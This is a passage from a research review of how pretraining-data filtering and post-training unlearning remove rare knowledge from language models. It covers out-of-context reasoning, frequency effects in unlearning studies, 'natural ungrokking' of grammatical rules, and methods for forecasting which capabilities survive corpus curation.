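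But the models had far more evidence than a few stray hints. Each hidden city had 5,045 training examples, and some of the other tasks used up to 32,000 examples relevant to a question. Performance was also unreliable, especially with complicated patterns. And the city task required less discovery than it may seem, because the model already knew about Paris and only had to connect it with a new name. A filter that worked would also have removed the equivalent background knowledge.

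Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to do this with hazardous knowledge. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and current models are much stronger than either, so these results are better read as a minimum for what today's models can do.

Later research found related abilities. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) cites a study in which models fine-tuned to choose risky options could sometimes describe themselves as risky, although no training example described them that way. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) concerns the reverse inference, in which a model uses facts from earlier training to interpret examples of behaviour.

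### Facts that can't be derived and conclusions that can

How much filtered information a model can rebuild depends on whether the remaining text determines it. Distances to three known cities are usually enough to locate a place, so deleting its name does little if the distances remain. But a model cannot recover a stranger's birthday once a filter removes every document that states or hints at it.

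A more sensitive filter may not stop a model from reaching a conclusion, because the premises may belong to the retain domain. For example, a model that can multiply could still work out the product of two numbers after that product was deleted from its training data. To prevent this, the developer would have to delete arithmetic itself or rely on another safeguard.

Many practical skills require both general theory and specific details that someone has to measure or look up. Chemistry explains why dough rises and roughly how temperature affects it, but a baker still has to find out how long a particular loaf needs in a particular oven. Likewise, general science might narrow the options in a hazardous project but leave some details unknown. Filtering those details out of the training data would then slow the project down, but a model could still help with the parts that follow from theory.

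Some evidence suggests that small models can derive only a little of what their training data leaves out. When asked how adults get botulism, one of Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes, so it had not derived even basic medical knowledge from the biology left in its corpus. Levine and colleagues showed several short computer programs to models trained on text from before 1931 and asked them to write new ones. The models solved only problems that needed one simple line or a small change to an example. One model, for instance, wrote a program to decode a cipher by changing a plus sign to a minus sign in the encoding program. The pre-1931 models did far worse than models trained on the web, but they improved slowly with size.

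It is unclear how far that improvement will continue. Levine and colleagues repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A model that could do so could also rebuild many conclusions that a filter had removed, but it still couldn't infer an arbitrary fact such as a stranger's birthday.

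### Setting a target for a real subject

To decide how sensitive a filter must be, a developer has to estimate how many target documents the corpus contains. If one document in 10,000 is a target, a random sample of a million documents will include about 100 targets. Experts can't read a million documents, so they would need software to pick out likely targets, and that software could miss the same ones the filter misses.

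Confirming that a filter is sensitive enough takes even more data. To be 95% confident that a filter misses fewer than one target in 1,000, a developer would have to test it on about 3,000 known targets and find no misses. A random sample would need 30 million documents to include that many targets. Collecting targets from specialist journals is easier, but it tests the filter on the most recognizable examples. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that accuracy on artificial documents was a poor guide to how well a filter worked, which shows the danger of relying on such a test.

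The developer also needs a curve showing how capability depends on the number of target documents the filter leaves behind. One way to get it is to start with the cleanest available corpus, add back 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 real target documents, and train a model on each version. Shilov and colleagues drew a similar curve for Spanish to measure leakage, but no comparable curve seems to have been published for a hazardous subject. The added documents should include some that the filter actually missed, because a model may learn different things from them than from typical targets. Repeated passes over the corpus also matter, since four passes over 100 leftover documents produce 400 exposures.

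Such experiments would have to cover several model sizes. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models got larger, but they warn that the trend could reverse if very large models can learn a dangerous capability from the few examples the filter misses. The tests should also measure performance on realistic tasks, not only how well a model predicts text.

Suppose these experiments found that a capability appeared at about 2,000 leftover documents, and the developer allowed a tenfold safety margin, so that no more than 200 could remain. With 100,000 target documents in the corpus, the filter would need a sensitivity of 99.8%. If the corpus actually contained 300,000, the filter would need a sensitivity of 99.93%, and one that achieved only 99.8% would leave 600 documents.

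## Is rare knowledge easier to remove after training?

Developers sometimes discover only after training that a model has learned something it should not have. They can then try unlearning, which changes the finished model to remove particular knowledge and takes far less compute than retraining on a filtered corpus. In most experiments, unlearning removes rare facts more completely than common ones. But a model that has stopped answering questions about a fact may still store it, and unlearning can also damage harmless knowledge related to the target.

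### Unlearning as optimisation

Most methods need two sets of examples. The forget set contains the material to remove, and the retain set is a sample of what the model should keep. Further training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

where each term is an average over its set, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly training protects the retain set. The retain loss is usually the ordinary loss for predicting the next token.

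The forget loss comes in several forms. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so each step makes the correct answer less likely. Since $-\ln p$ has no upper limit as the answer's probability $p$ falls, gradient ascent has no natural stopping point and can ruin the whole model. Preference-style losses, such as negative preference optimization (NPO), treat the correct answer as a rejected one, and their gradients shrink as that answer becomes unlikely. Refusal training teaches the model to reply "I don't know".

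### The effect of frequency

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, tested whether a fact's frequency in training affects how well these methods remove it. They invented biographies of 10,000 people, wrote 60,000 questions and answers about them, and trained models with 20 million to 210 million parameters from scratch. One sixth of the people formed the common group, whose biographies appeared ten times as often as the rest. Another sixth formed the rare group. The models trained on questions about half of the people. By the end of training, they scored about 80% on questions about the other half, with little difference between the groups.

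The researchers then made the models unlearn one attribute at a time, such as each person's employer, using only questions and answers. Afterwards they tested the models on the questions and on completing a biography from its opening words. When they used gradient ascent on the smallest model, question accuracy fell below 20% for both groups, but accuracy on completing biographies fell about 20 points further for the rare group than for the common group. The model had therefore kept more of the underlying knowledge about the common group, even though it could no longer answer most questions about them.

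A preference-style loss produced the same pattern, but refusal training left accuracy on completing biographies above 98% for both groups, probably because the models had only memorized the phrase "I don't know". Rarity therefore makes knowledge easier to remove only if the method disturbs the stored knowledge itself.

Even the biographies in the rare group each appeared about 100 times, because training lasted 100 passes. Lu and Zhang's small models needed about that many exposures to recall most facts, so the experiment provides little evidence about facts a model has barely learned. The extra biographies in the common group also used new sentence templates, so either the added exposures or the more varied wording could have made those facts harder to remove.

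Larger models suppressed the answers more effectively but kept more of the biographical knowledge. Testing only with questions would therefore overstate unlearning's success most for the larger models.

Krishnan and colleagues found a similar effect of frequency with real facts in OLMo-7B, whose training data is public. The questions covered capitals, book authors and miscellaneous facts from Wikipedia. They measured each fact's frequency by counting how often its two names occurred within 200 tokens of each other. The common facts were at least 100 times as frequent as the rare ones. For the same loss of general ability, the model forgot the rare facts more thoroughly. Even when it stopped answering rephrased questions about the common facts, it could still judge whether a proposed answer was true about as well as before.

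Other results mostly agree. *The Silence of the Facts* (Borisiuk, Savchenko et al., 2026) found that popular entities were harder to remove from larger models, while rare facts were much easier to remove without side effects. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) reports that one gradient ascent update to a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model raised the loss by 0.037 on proper nouns and 0.016 on common nouns. Proper nouns are usually rarer than common nouns, but the two also differ in other ways.

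Which facts are easier to remove can depend on the unlearning method. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tried to remove knowledge of Harry Potter and of US senators from four models. They scored each question by how prominent and well connected the names in it were. Before unlearning, the models had better recall on questions with higher scores (correlations of 0.39 to 0.51). The correlation stayed positive after training the models to give generic replacements for the answers. It turned negative (−0.14 to −0.25) after gradient ascent with a penalty for changes on other text, which suggests that the models had lost the best-connected facts first.

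This does not directly contradict Krishnan and colleagues, because the score depends on the names in the question rather than on how often the training data stated the fact. The negative correlation is also hard to reconcile with another result from Shah and colleagues. Questions that appealed to authority, such as one addressed to "a Hogwarts records official", had the highest average scores, so they should have produced less recall after gradient ascent. Instead, they raised recall by 5 to 17 points in every model.

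### Harmless facts near the target

If rare facts are easier to remove, developers should be able to remove obscure hazardous details more easily than widely published ones. But harmless rare facts that share vocabulary and concepts with the target may be lost first, because an update that weakens the target could also weaken them. The retain set gives them little protection, since a few hundred or thousand examples cannot cover the long tail of rare facts.

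There is good evidence that unlearning also damages knowledge related to what it removes. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model forget 100 different sets of 50 Wikipedia passages, one set at a time. After gradient ascent without a retain loss, perplexity rose 5.2-fold on the forgotten passages, 3.8-fold on others about the same subject and 2.4-fold on other subjects. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 points respectively. Gentler methods did much less damage but also forgot less. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) reports that damage in image classifiers is also concentrated near the deleted examples.

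Standard benchmarks can miss this damage. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025), researchers tested a model after using RMU to remove hazardous biology knowledge. RMU pushes the model's internal activity in a random direction when the model processes text from the forget set. The average score on one set of harmless questions fell from 7.8 to 4.5, while scores on standard tests changed only modestly.

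These studies measure damage by subject rather than by rarity. No published test seems to have compared rare and common harmless facts at the same distance from a target. Krishnan and colleagues' controlled study couldn't make this comparison because everyone in the group used to measure side effects appeared at the lower frequency. Giving half of that group ten times as many biographies would allow a direct comparison.

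Borisiuk and colleagues found that removing popular entities often damaged related knowledge, while removing rare facts did not. Rare harmless facts are therefore probably most at risk when the knowledge being removed is well known and takes more forceful training to erase.

### Forgetting too little and too much

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways that removing knowledge can fail. In *under-forgetting*, the target knowledge comes back when someone rephrases a question or asks it indirectly. In *over-forgetting*, the model loses knowledge it should have kept.

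One of the researchers' targets was the 1986 Challenger disaster, which they divided into 25 facts. A direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart. A reverse question asks which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, and an indirect one asks about "the disaster of January 1986" without naming the shuttle. They phrased each question in many ways and counted a fact as forgotten only if none of the answers revealed it.

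Peleg and colleagues tested several methods on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, using two training sets. The first was based on *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), which introduced a set of questions about less prominent historical facts. The second was new and combined direct and reverse questions to forget with a wide range of related facts to keep. The methods included JensUn, from the earlier paper; JensUn++, Peleg and colleagues' improved version; and GradDiff, which is gradient ascent with a retain loss.

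| Method | Target facts still known, earlier data | Other facts known, earlier data | Target facts still known, new data | Other facts known, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 51% | 100% | 51% |
| GradDiff | 16% | 24% | 4% | 45% |
| NPO | 96% | 41% | 12% | 40% |
| RMU | 100% | 47% | 100% | 50% |
| JensUn | 12% | 46% | 0% | 49% |
| JensUn++ | 4% | 47% | 0% | 51% |

With the earlier data, the NPO model revealed only 16% of the facts on direct questions but 92% on reverse questions. The new data fixed most of this problem, so the choice of examples mattered about as much as the choice of method.

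Unlearning with the earlier data also removed many facts that were closely related to the target but should have been kept. The original model correctly answered 44% of questions about the shuttle Challenger that were unrelated to the disaster, such as the year of its first flight. After unlearning, accuracy on these questions was between 0% and 16% for every method, even when the model still did well on more distant topics. The new data included such facts in the retain set. To protect facts related to a rare subject, a developer would similarly need someone who knows the subject well enough to list them.

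### Deleting data and deleting knowledge

A forget set often lists particular documents, although other documents may contain the same facts. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that researchers have confused two goals. Deleting data, which they call untraining, should produce the model that would have resulted from training without the listed examples. Deleting knowledge should produce the model that would have resulted from training without any example of that knowledge, listed or not. If $A$ is the training algorithm, $D$ the corpus, $S$ the list and $S_{\text{full}}$ every relevant example, the two goals are

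$$A(D \setminus S) \qquad \text{and} \qquad A(D \setminus S_{\text{full}})$$

Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a forget set of two circles and a star. The remaining data contain several other circles but fewer stars. A model retrained without the forget set still recognizes circles, including the deleted ones, but gets the deleted star wrong. In Feldman's terms, the original model had memorized the star but not the circles. Even perfect deletion of the data could therefore leave a model that still knows a common fact.

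For rare facts, the two goals are nearly the same. Suppose each source of a fact has a 90% chance of being on a list, and a developer retrains the model without the listed sources.

| Sources of the fact | Chance that the list includes them all | Average number left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 5 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 5 |
| 1,000 | effectively zero | 100 |

A model that needs 10 to 100 exposures could probably still learn only the last of these facts.

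In practice, the sources are hard to find. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) points out that the full pretraining corpus is usually unavailable to people who study unlearning. Sources also overlap. The benchmark *DUSK* (2026) uses documents that contain both unique facts and facts that also appear in other documents. None of nine recent methods reliably removed the unique facts without also erasing shared ones.

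Unlearning can still work with an incomplete forget set, because unlearning methods may affect more than the examples they use. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) reports that hiding up to about 30% of the forget data made little difference. But hiding parts of the documents in a forget set is a milder problem than leaving out every document that states a particular fact. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments with corrupted training data in which methods designed to delete data failed badly when the forget set contained only some of the corrupted examples.

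A forget set can also include facts the model never knew. *Confess What You Know* (2026) examines this mismatch as a cause of poor unlearning. The mismatch is more likely with rare subjects, because models fail to learn many rare facts. Developers should therefore check which facts a model knows before trying to remove them.

### Indirect questions

A model that no longer answers direct questions about a person may still use what it knows about them. In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) tried to make the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 forget Elon Musk. Their multiple-choice questions described a person without naming them and asked which other fact was true of that person. They used only questions that the original model had answered correctly.

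After NPO, the overlap between the model's direct answers and the correct ones fell from 0.31 to 0.11. But the model still answered 65% of the indirect questions correctly and named Musk in its reasoning on 92% of them. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered only 35% correctly, but its accuracy on questions about other people also fell, to 37%.

Maharjan and Liu then repeated the test with other people. Models named popular people in their reasoning in more than 74% of cases. They never named little-known people, but answered 60% to 90% of the questions about them correctly. Maharjan and Liu consider the unnamed cases the greater privacy risk, since a check for forbidden names would miss them.

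This is the strongest evidence against the idea that rare knowledge is easy to remove. It may overstate how much knowledge remains, because recognizing the right answer in a list is easier than producing it. The results are compatible with Krishnan and colleagues' if unlearning weakens rare facts more than common ones but leaves enough for a model to pick the right option.

A model can also infer a deleted fact from others it retains. In one example from *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), unlearning removed the fact that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. This could still be inferred from the firm's link to Brookfield Office Properties and that company's ownership of the building. Counting such inferences reduced the measured effectiveness of unlearning by at least 20% in most cases.

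One response is to remove the supporting facts as well. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes a method that searches for chains of facts leading to the target and removes some of those facts. This reduces under-forgetting but risks more over-forgetting, since the supporting facts may be harmless and useful. An isolated rare fact has few such chains, so it should be easier to remove than an equally rare fact about a famous company.

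### When to rely on unlearning

The case for unlearning is strongest when a developer discovers a short list of isolated facts to remove after training. Such facts appear in few sources and have few other facts supporting them, and gradient-based methods seem to remove them more thoroughly than common ones. With good training data, JensUn++ hid all 25 facts about the Challenger disaster from every form of question tested, and the model kept nearly all its other measured knowledge.

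However, JensUn++ works by teaching the model to refuse. Krishnan and colleagues found that simple refusal training left the knowledge almost intact, so a model's failure to answer questions does not prove that the facts are gone. Hiding answers is also weak protection for an open-weight model, since further training undoes unlearning far sooner than filtering.

Many benchmarks also make unlearning look easier than it is, because they fine-tune a model on invented facts and then remove those facts. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports that models handling both images and text forget pretrained knowledge more slowly than fine-tuned knowledge. In *Anatomy of Unlearning* (2026), Borisiuk and colleagues found that models kept 10% to 50% more of their other knowledge if they were fine-tuned on the target facts before unlearning them. Removing facts directly from pretrained models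 was unstable.

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most experiments use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Krishnan and colleagues' results suggest that more of the retained knowledge will be hidden in larger models. The survey adds that compressing a model to make it cheaper to run can bring unlearned knowledge back, and that current methods cannot yet handle a long series of separate removal requests.

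A whole hazardous subject is harder to remove than a list of facts, because unlearning might remove its rare details and leave the common background. Removal can be more selective if a developer builds removable parameters into the model before training. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) applies that approach to about six million Wikipedia articles, to try to remove what a model learned only from one article while keeping the facts that other articles share.

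## Can one predict which capabilities survive when a corpus is curated?

A developer who curates a corpus can predict some effects fairly well, such as the average change in recall of rare facts, but predicting whether a particular rare skill will survive is much harder. The most direct test of such predictions comes from a small language model that learned a simple rule of English and then lost it, even though the evidence for the rule stayed in its training data.

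### A rule learned and then lost

Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained a model with 11.5 million parameters on about 290 million tokens of filtered web text. They tested whether it favored "she" or "he" after openings such as "Sue cried because". The model generally favored "he", so it could answer correctly only by using the name. Openings such as "Tom cried because", where the name also points to "he", served as a control.

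In one run, the model chose correctly on 94% of new test items by step 925. By step 3,500 it got almost all of them wrong, while still getting the control items right. Li and Sreedhar call this *natural ungrokking*, because the model stops following a general rule during ordinary training on an unchanging mix of text.

They argue that whether the rule survives depends on how often the training text supports it. In TinyStories, a corpus of simple children's stories, "she" follows soon after a feminine cue about once every 600 tokens, and the rule survived in all nine runs. Such cases are much rarer in the web text, and the rule survived in none of the nine runs there, though one ended at 77% accuracy, just under the 80% that counted as survival. The researchers also varied the amount of distinct text, from 1.5 tokens per parameter to the full corpus. This changed how far accuracy fell but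 never whether the rule survived. In six of the nine web runs, accuracy was still changing a lot when training stopped, so their final accuracy may not be where it would have settled.

The same rise and fall occurs in public models. In the Pythia family, every model from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters learned the rule early. Those with fewer than 410 million parameters then lost it, the smallest most of all, while the larger ones kept it.

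Li and Sreedhar explain the loss as displacement by a commoner pattern. They measured the margin

$$m = \ln p(\text{she}) - \ln p(\text{he})$$

after girls' names. In the two web runs where the measurement was reliable, the margin fell below zero within 100 steps of the collapse in accuracy. Averaged over the full-corpus runs, it ended at +3.68 for TinyStories, which makes "she" about 40 times as likely as "he", and at −0.52 for web text, which makes "he" about 1.7 times as likely. The model still knew that a pronoun belonged there, but the general preference for "he" had become stronger than the effect of the name.

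### Reversing the evidence and putting it back

The two corpora differ in many ways besides the frequency of "she", so the researchers also edited TinyStories itself. When they changed "she" to "he" after every girl's name, all three runs lost the rule. When they changed only 44% of these cases, which left about as many supporting examples as competing ones, one run clearly kept the rule and the results for the other two were unclear.

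They repeated the experiment with the rule that "an" comes before a vowel sound, changing some cases of "an" to "a". The last column of the table gives the ratio that would result from deleting the same share of supporting examples instead of reversing them. It is calculated from their counts of 485,862 supporting and 20,731 competing examples.

| Share of "an" examples reversed | Supporting examples per competing one | Final accuracy | Ratio after deletion instead |
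|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.4 | 96% | 23.4 |
| 50% | 0.92 | 67% | 11.7 |
| 66.7% | 0.47 | 49% | 7.8 |
| 75% | 0.32 | 29% | 5.9 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 13% | 2.3 |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Accuracy fell steadily with the ratio, and unrelated rules were unaffected. But filtering is much milder than this, because it deletes examples rather than reversing them. Deleting 90% of the supporting examples would still leave more than two for every competing one, and only a cut of about 96% would make the two equal. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that contradictory text can destroy a rule, but weaker evidence about the effects of filtering.

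Restoring the rule was harder. Li and Sreedhar added documents to the web corpus in which "she" followed girls' names and "he" followed boys' names. No run recovered the rule, even with supporting examples three times as frequent as in TinyStories. Putting all the added documents before the usual point of collapse did not help either. One of those runs reached 100% while it was training on the added documents, but lost the rule once they stopped.

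Li and Sreedhar conclude that a rule is easy to destroy and hard to restore, but their two experiments used names differently. To destroy the rule, they edited sentences with the same kind of names that appeared in the test. To restore it, they added documents with 24 names that the test deliberately left out, so the model had to generalize from those names to others. The added documents may have failed because they were too narrow. Trying to restore the rule with hundreds of different names, or with the tested names, would show whether the rule is hard to restore or the documents were too narrow.

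### The predictions that failed

Li and Sreedhar wrote down 42 predictions before looking at the relevant data. Of these, 22 were correct, 12 were wrong, and 8 could not be scored because a validity check failed. An early attempt to predict survival from the amount of training data alone was wrong. So were the predictions that added support would restore the pronoun rule and that the rule for "an" would survive when supporting and competing examples were nearly equal.

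The most important failures concern the threshold. The researchers expected a rule to survive when its supporting evidence outweighed the competing evidence, and predicted that the rules lost on web text would have the lowest ratios of supporting to competing evidence. The two gender rules were lost, but the researchers' counting program gave them a ratio of 6.9, higher than the 2.5 and 4.9 of two rules that survived. The program had missed all the girls' names in the web text. A simpler count of adjacent words found 4,547 supporting and 9,908 competing examples for the pronoun rule, a ratio of 0.46, which fits the theory. But the researchers made that count after they knew the results and have not yet tested it on new runs.

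They also say that both rules fail within a factor of two of equal evidence. But for "an", they tested no ratio between 0.92, where accuracy had dropped, and 23.4, where the rule held. The threshold could lie anywhere in that gap, which includes the ratio of 2.3 that a 90% deletion would produce.

### What each predictor can tell a developer

Supporting and competing evidence are only two of the quantities a developer could measure before a full training run.

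| Predictor | What it forecasts best | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Count of direct examples | Average recall of many similar facts | Takes no account of spacing or competing text |
| Ratio of supporting to competing examples | Whether a rule can overcome a commoner habit | Unknown threshold, and results that depend on the method of counting |
| Task complexity | The order in which models learn artificial tasks | No reliable measure for most real skills |
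| Model size | How much rarer a fact a larger model can learn | Extrapolation from small models |
| Indirect support | Which skills are likely to be robust | Losses from about zero to 29 points for similar-looking rules |
| Influence estimates | Which documents deserve a closer look | Poor estimates for large groups of redundant documents |
| Small training runs | Which corpus gives the better average score | Rankings that change with size or training settings |

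Counts predict averages better than individual cases. The recall formula in *Predictable Confabulations* explained 74% to 94% of the variation within a single model family, but only 60% across families. At 60%, the typical error is still 63% as large as from guessing the average every time. Each data point also combines about ten references, so errors for a single fact would be larger.

Making a model larger can partly make up for facts appearing less often in its training data. In small models, Gu and colleagues found that a model ten times as large could learn facts 14 times as rare. If that ratio holds, a model about 7.4 times as large could make up for a 90% cut in how often a fact appears. They also found abrupt thresholds in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, which suggests that the pattern continues at those sizes, though the exact ratio may not.

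Complexity is harder to use for prediction. The utility rule of Huang and colleagues works well for artificial tasks, but nobody knows which features a real skill needs or how important each one is. A developer can say that a skill with five unfamiliar steps will probably need more examples than a skill with one, but not how many more.

Indirect support has a similar problem. The experiments with withheld constructions showed that related sentences can teach much of a grammatical rule, but researchers had to retrain models to find out how much. Counting related text beforehand would not have revealed that transformers need direct examples of "only".

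Influence estimates look like a way round this, since they aim to find the documents that matter. As *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) explains, these methods treat the effect of a set of documents as the sum of their separate effects:

$$\phi(D) \approx \sum_{i \in D} \tau_i$$

Here $\phi(D)$ is some measurement of a model trained on the documents $D$, such as its loss on a question, and $\tau_i$ is the estimated contribution of document $i$. The paper describes a standard test of this assumption, which compares the summed contributions with results from models retrained on random subsets of the data.

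The assumption can fail badly for a 90% cut. On the S-shaped curve through Lu and Zhang's results, losing one of 1,000 exposures lowers recall by about 0.002 percentage points. Adding up 900 such losses predicts a fall of 1.6 points, but recall on the curve falls by about 18 points, from 98% to 80%. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) also identifies redundancy as a cause of poor estimates.

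A document can also score highly for the wrong reason. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that the score may reflect a feature the document shares with the question that is merely correlated with the relevant one. Dai and colleagues interpret their scores as the effect of giving a sentence more weight, not as a direct forecast of retraining without it. Influence estimates are therefore most useful for choosing which documents to remove in a real experiment.

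### Small models as a forecast for large ones

The obvious experiment is to train small models on the original and curated versions of a corpus, then assume that the version that works better for them will also work better for a large model. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested this assumption.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 corpora, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. For about 80% of the 300 possible pairs of corpora, the ranking at 150 million parameters matched the ranking at 1 billion, compared with 50% for guessing. Eight methods that fitted a curve to results from several sizes and extrapolated to the largest did no better for the same amount of computation.

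Prediction accuracy varied greatly between tests. Tiny models were enough to predict the ranking on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were little better than guessing until the experiment was nearly as large as the final model.

Training settings can matter as much as model size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that a slight change in the learning rate reversed the ranking of two versions of the same corpus, one with stricter deduplication. They compared 23 corpora and tuned the large models separately for each, as a developer would. The rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75 when the small models used ordinary learning rates, but above 0.92 when they used very low ones. Lowering the learning rate is an easy and useful improvement, but the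 largest models tested had only 1 billion parameters and trained on each text once.

A better way of scoring small models also helps. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models predicted each token of worked solutions written by a stronger model. A small model may predict the tokens of a solution it could never produce, so differences between corpora show up earlier. On the *DataDecide* corpora, this method ranked more than 85% of pairs correctly with about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used to train the billion-parameter model. However, the best version of the score gave extra weight to common tokens, so it may be a poor guide to performance on rare words and names even if it predicts average performance well.

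Some rankings reverse predictably with scale. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that the best filter kept 3% of the text at a budget of $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations and 30% at $10^{23}$. A developer who chose a filter using small models and applied it unchanged to a large one would delete too much. The unfiltered web text of Mohri and colleagues likewise went from the worst corpus to the best as computation increased. The best number of repetitions can also change, over a much smaller range of model sizes. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), 36 passes over a small corpus beat 24 passes for models with 35 million parameters, and the order reversed at 80 million.

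Average scores are steadier than scores on individual benchmarks. In *FLUX*, the overall ranking of three corpora was the same at 530 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, but the top two changed places on ARC Easy between 530 million and 1 billion. A rare skill is far narrower than ARC Easy. *Signal and Noise* (2025) distinguishes picking the better corpus from predicting the score a model will reach. A developer who wants to know whether a skill will survive needs to predict the score, but most of these studies test how well one can pick the better corpus.

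A more basic problem is that a small model may be below the threshold that Gu and colleagues found, with or without the filter. It would then score near zero both times, which would look like evidence that the filter is harmless.

### A forecast for one niche skill

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 7 billion parameters on one pass through 5 trillion tokens. One rare skill in the corpus is calculating the area of a field from an old Irish land deed. Irish surveyors measured land with a perch of 21 feet, while the statute perch is 16.5 feet. A model that uses the statute perch will calculate an area 38% too small. A new quality filter happens to remove 90% of the pages about these deeds. All the counts in the table are invented.

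| What the skill requires | Before the filter | After the filter | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying lengths and converting areas | Millions of examples | Almost unchanged | Survives |
| Knowing that the Irish perch was 21 feet | 2,000 statements | 200 statements | Uncertain |
| Using 21 feet in Irish deeds instead of 16.5 | 2,000 supporting and 500 competing examples | 200 supporting and 500 competing examples | Uncertain |
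| Knowing the exceptions in particular parishes | 50 statements each | 5 statements each | Mostly lost |

The arithmetic will survive because school exercises and other calculations teach it. The effect on the parish exceptions is also easy to predict. On the curve used above, recall of them falls from about 64% to 10%, and the model may not have learned many of them even from the full corpus.

The predictors give different answers for the length of the perch. Based on the number of exposures alone, recall would fall only from 99% to 90%. But 200 statements in 5 trillion tokens is one every 25 billion, and extending Gu and colleagues' threshold to this size gives a limit of about one every 21 billion, so the fact would be slightly too rare to be learned. Both estimates come from much smaller models, and neither is accurate enough to settle such a close case.

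The model might also know the length and still not use it. The filter cuts the ratio of supporting to competing examples from 4 to 0.4, a level at which Li and Sreedhar's small models lost both rules they studied. But Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters kept the pronoun rule, and this model is 17 times that size. The forecast also depends on which pages the filter removes. If the filter also deleted 90% of the competing examples, the ratio would stay at 4.

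Only a training run can settle the two uncertain rows, and a small run must be designed carefully. Suppose the developer trains a model with 70 million parameters on a random 1% of the filtered corpus. That sample will contain about two statements of the perch's length, too few for any model to learn from. Keeping all 200 would make the fact 100 times as frequent as in the real corpus. The developer would need about 400 statements to put the fact as close to the small model's estimated threshold as it is to the large model's. Repeating this at several model sizes would show whether the estimate holds or whether recall rises or falls as models grow.

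The test should include direct questions about the length and problems that require the model to work out areas from deeds that don't mention it. It should use the finished model, because an intermediate version might still follow a rule that later training displaces. If the skill matters, restoring the deleted pages may take less work than predicting the effect of losing them.

### Why average loss hides the damage

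Average loss would be almost useless as a warning. Suppose the loss on the decisive word rose by 5 in all 2,000 of the original statements. Over 5 trillion tokens, the average would rise by only two billionths. *Selecting Repetition Counts* treats a difference of 0.008 between two training plans as slight, and that difference is about four million times as large as this rise.

A filter that leaves easier text behind lowers the training loss, even if the model gets worse. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* therefore doesn't use training loss to compare corpora. Measuring every model on the same text avoids this problem, but common words still dominate the average loss. Across 18 models, Patel and colleagues found that loss on general web text had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with scores on hard reasoning tests. A combination of measurements they made on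 worked solutions had a rank correlation of 0.81 with those scores.

Displacement is particularly hard to see in the loss. A model that always predicts "he" does well on the many sentences where "he" is right, and its low loss on those can outweigh its errors after girls' names. Li and Sreedhar found no sign in the loss curve that the rule had been lost.

Benchmark averages have a similar weakness when a developer chooses data to improve them. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, a corpus selected to resemble ten standard tests gave the best average on those tests, 66.5. Its average on a separate set of tests was 44.2, below the 46.3 of an ordinary filtered corpus.

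### Facts, skills and hazardous expertise

Isolated facts are the easiest to forecast in bulk. If a filter leaves 1,000 similar facts with five mentions each, and each fact has a 10% chance of surviving, a developer can expect the model to recall about 100 of them. Predicting which 100 is much harder, because recall depends on wording, spacing, and which facts come late in training. The loss of a particular fact is easier to predict when the filter deletes every source and hint of it.

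For shared skills, predicting whether a skill will survive is usually easier than predicting how well. A model will not lose the ability to subtract because a filter removes one set of exercises. A rule that has a strong competitor or is tied to a particular word may be fragile, and small training runs are most useful for testing such rules. Many grammatical rules appear even in models with a few million parameters, so researchers can remove the relevant examples and check whether the rule is still learned. Larger models may retain a rule that small ones lose, as in the Pythia family, so a loss in a small model is a reason for concern but doesn't establish that a larger model will lose the rule too.

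Hazardous expertise combines isolated details with shared skills, so it is much harder to predict what someone could still do with a model that has lost many of the details but kept the general science. Small models score near chance on the relevant questions even when their training data is unfiltered, so they can't show how much a larger model would lose. Measuring how well small models follow expert solutions, as Patel and colleagues did, might reveal differences earlier, but so far they have used this measure to rank corpora only for ordinary multiple-choice tests.

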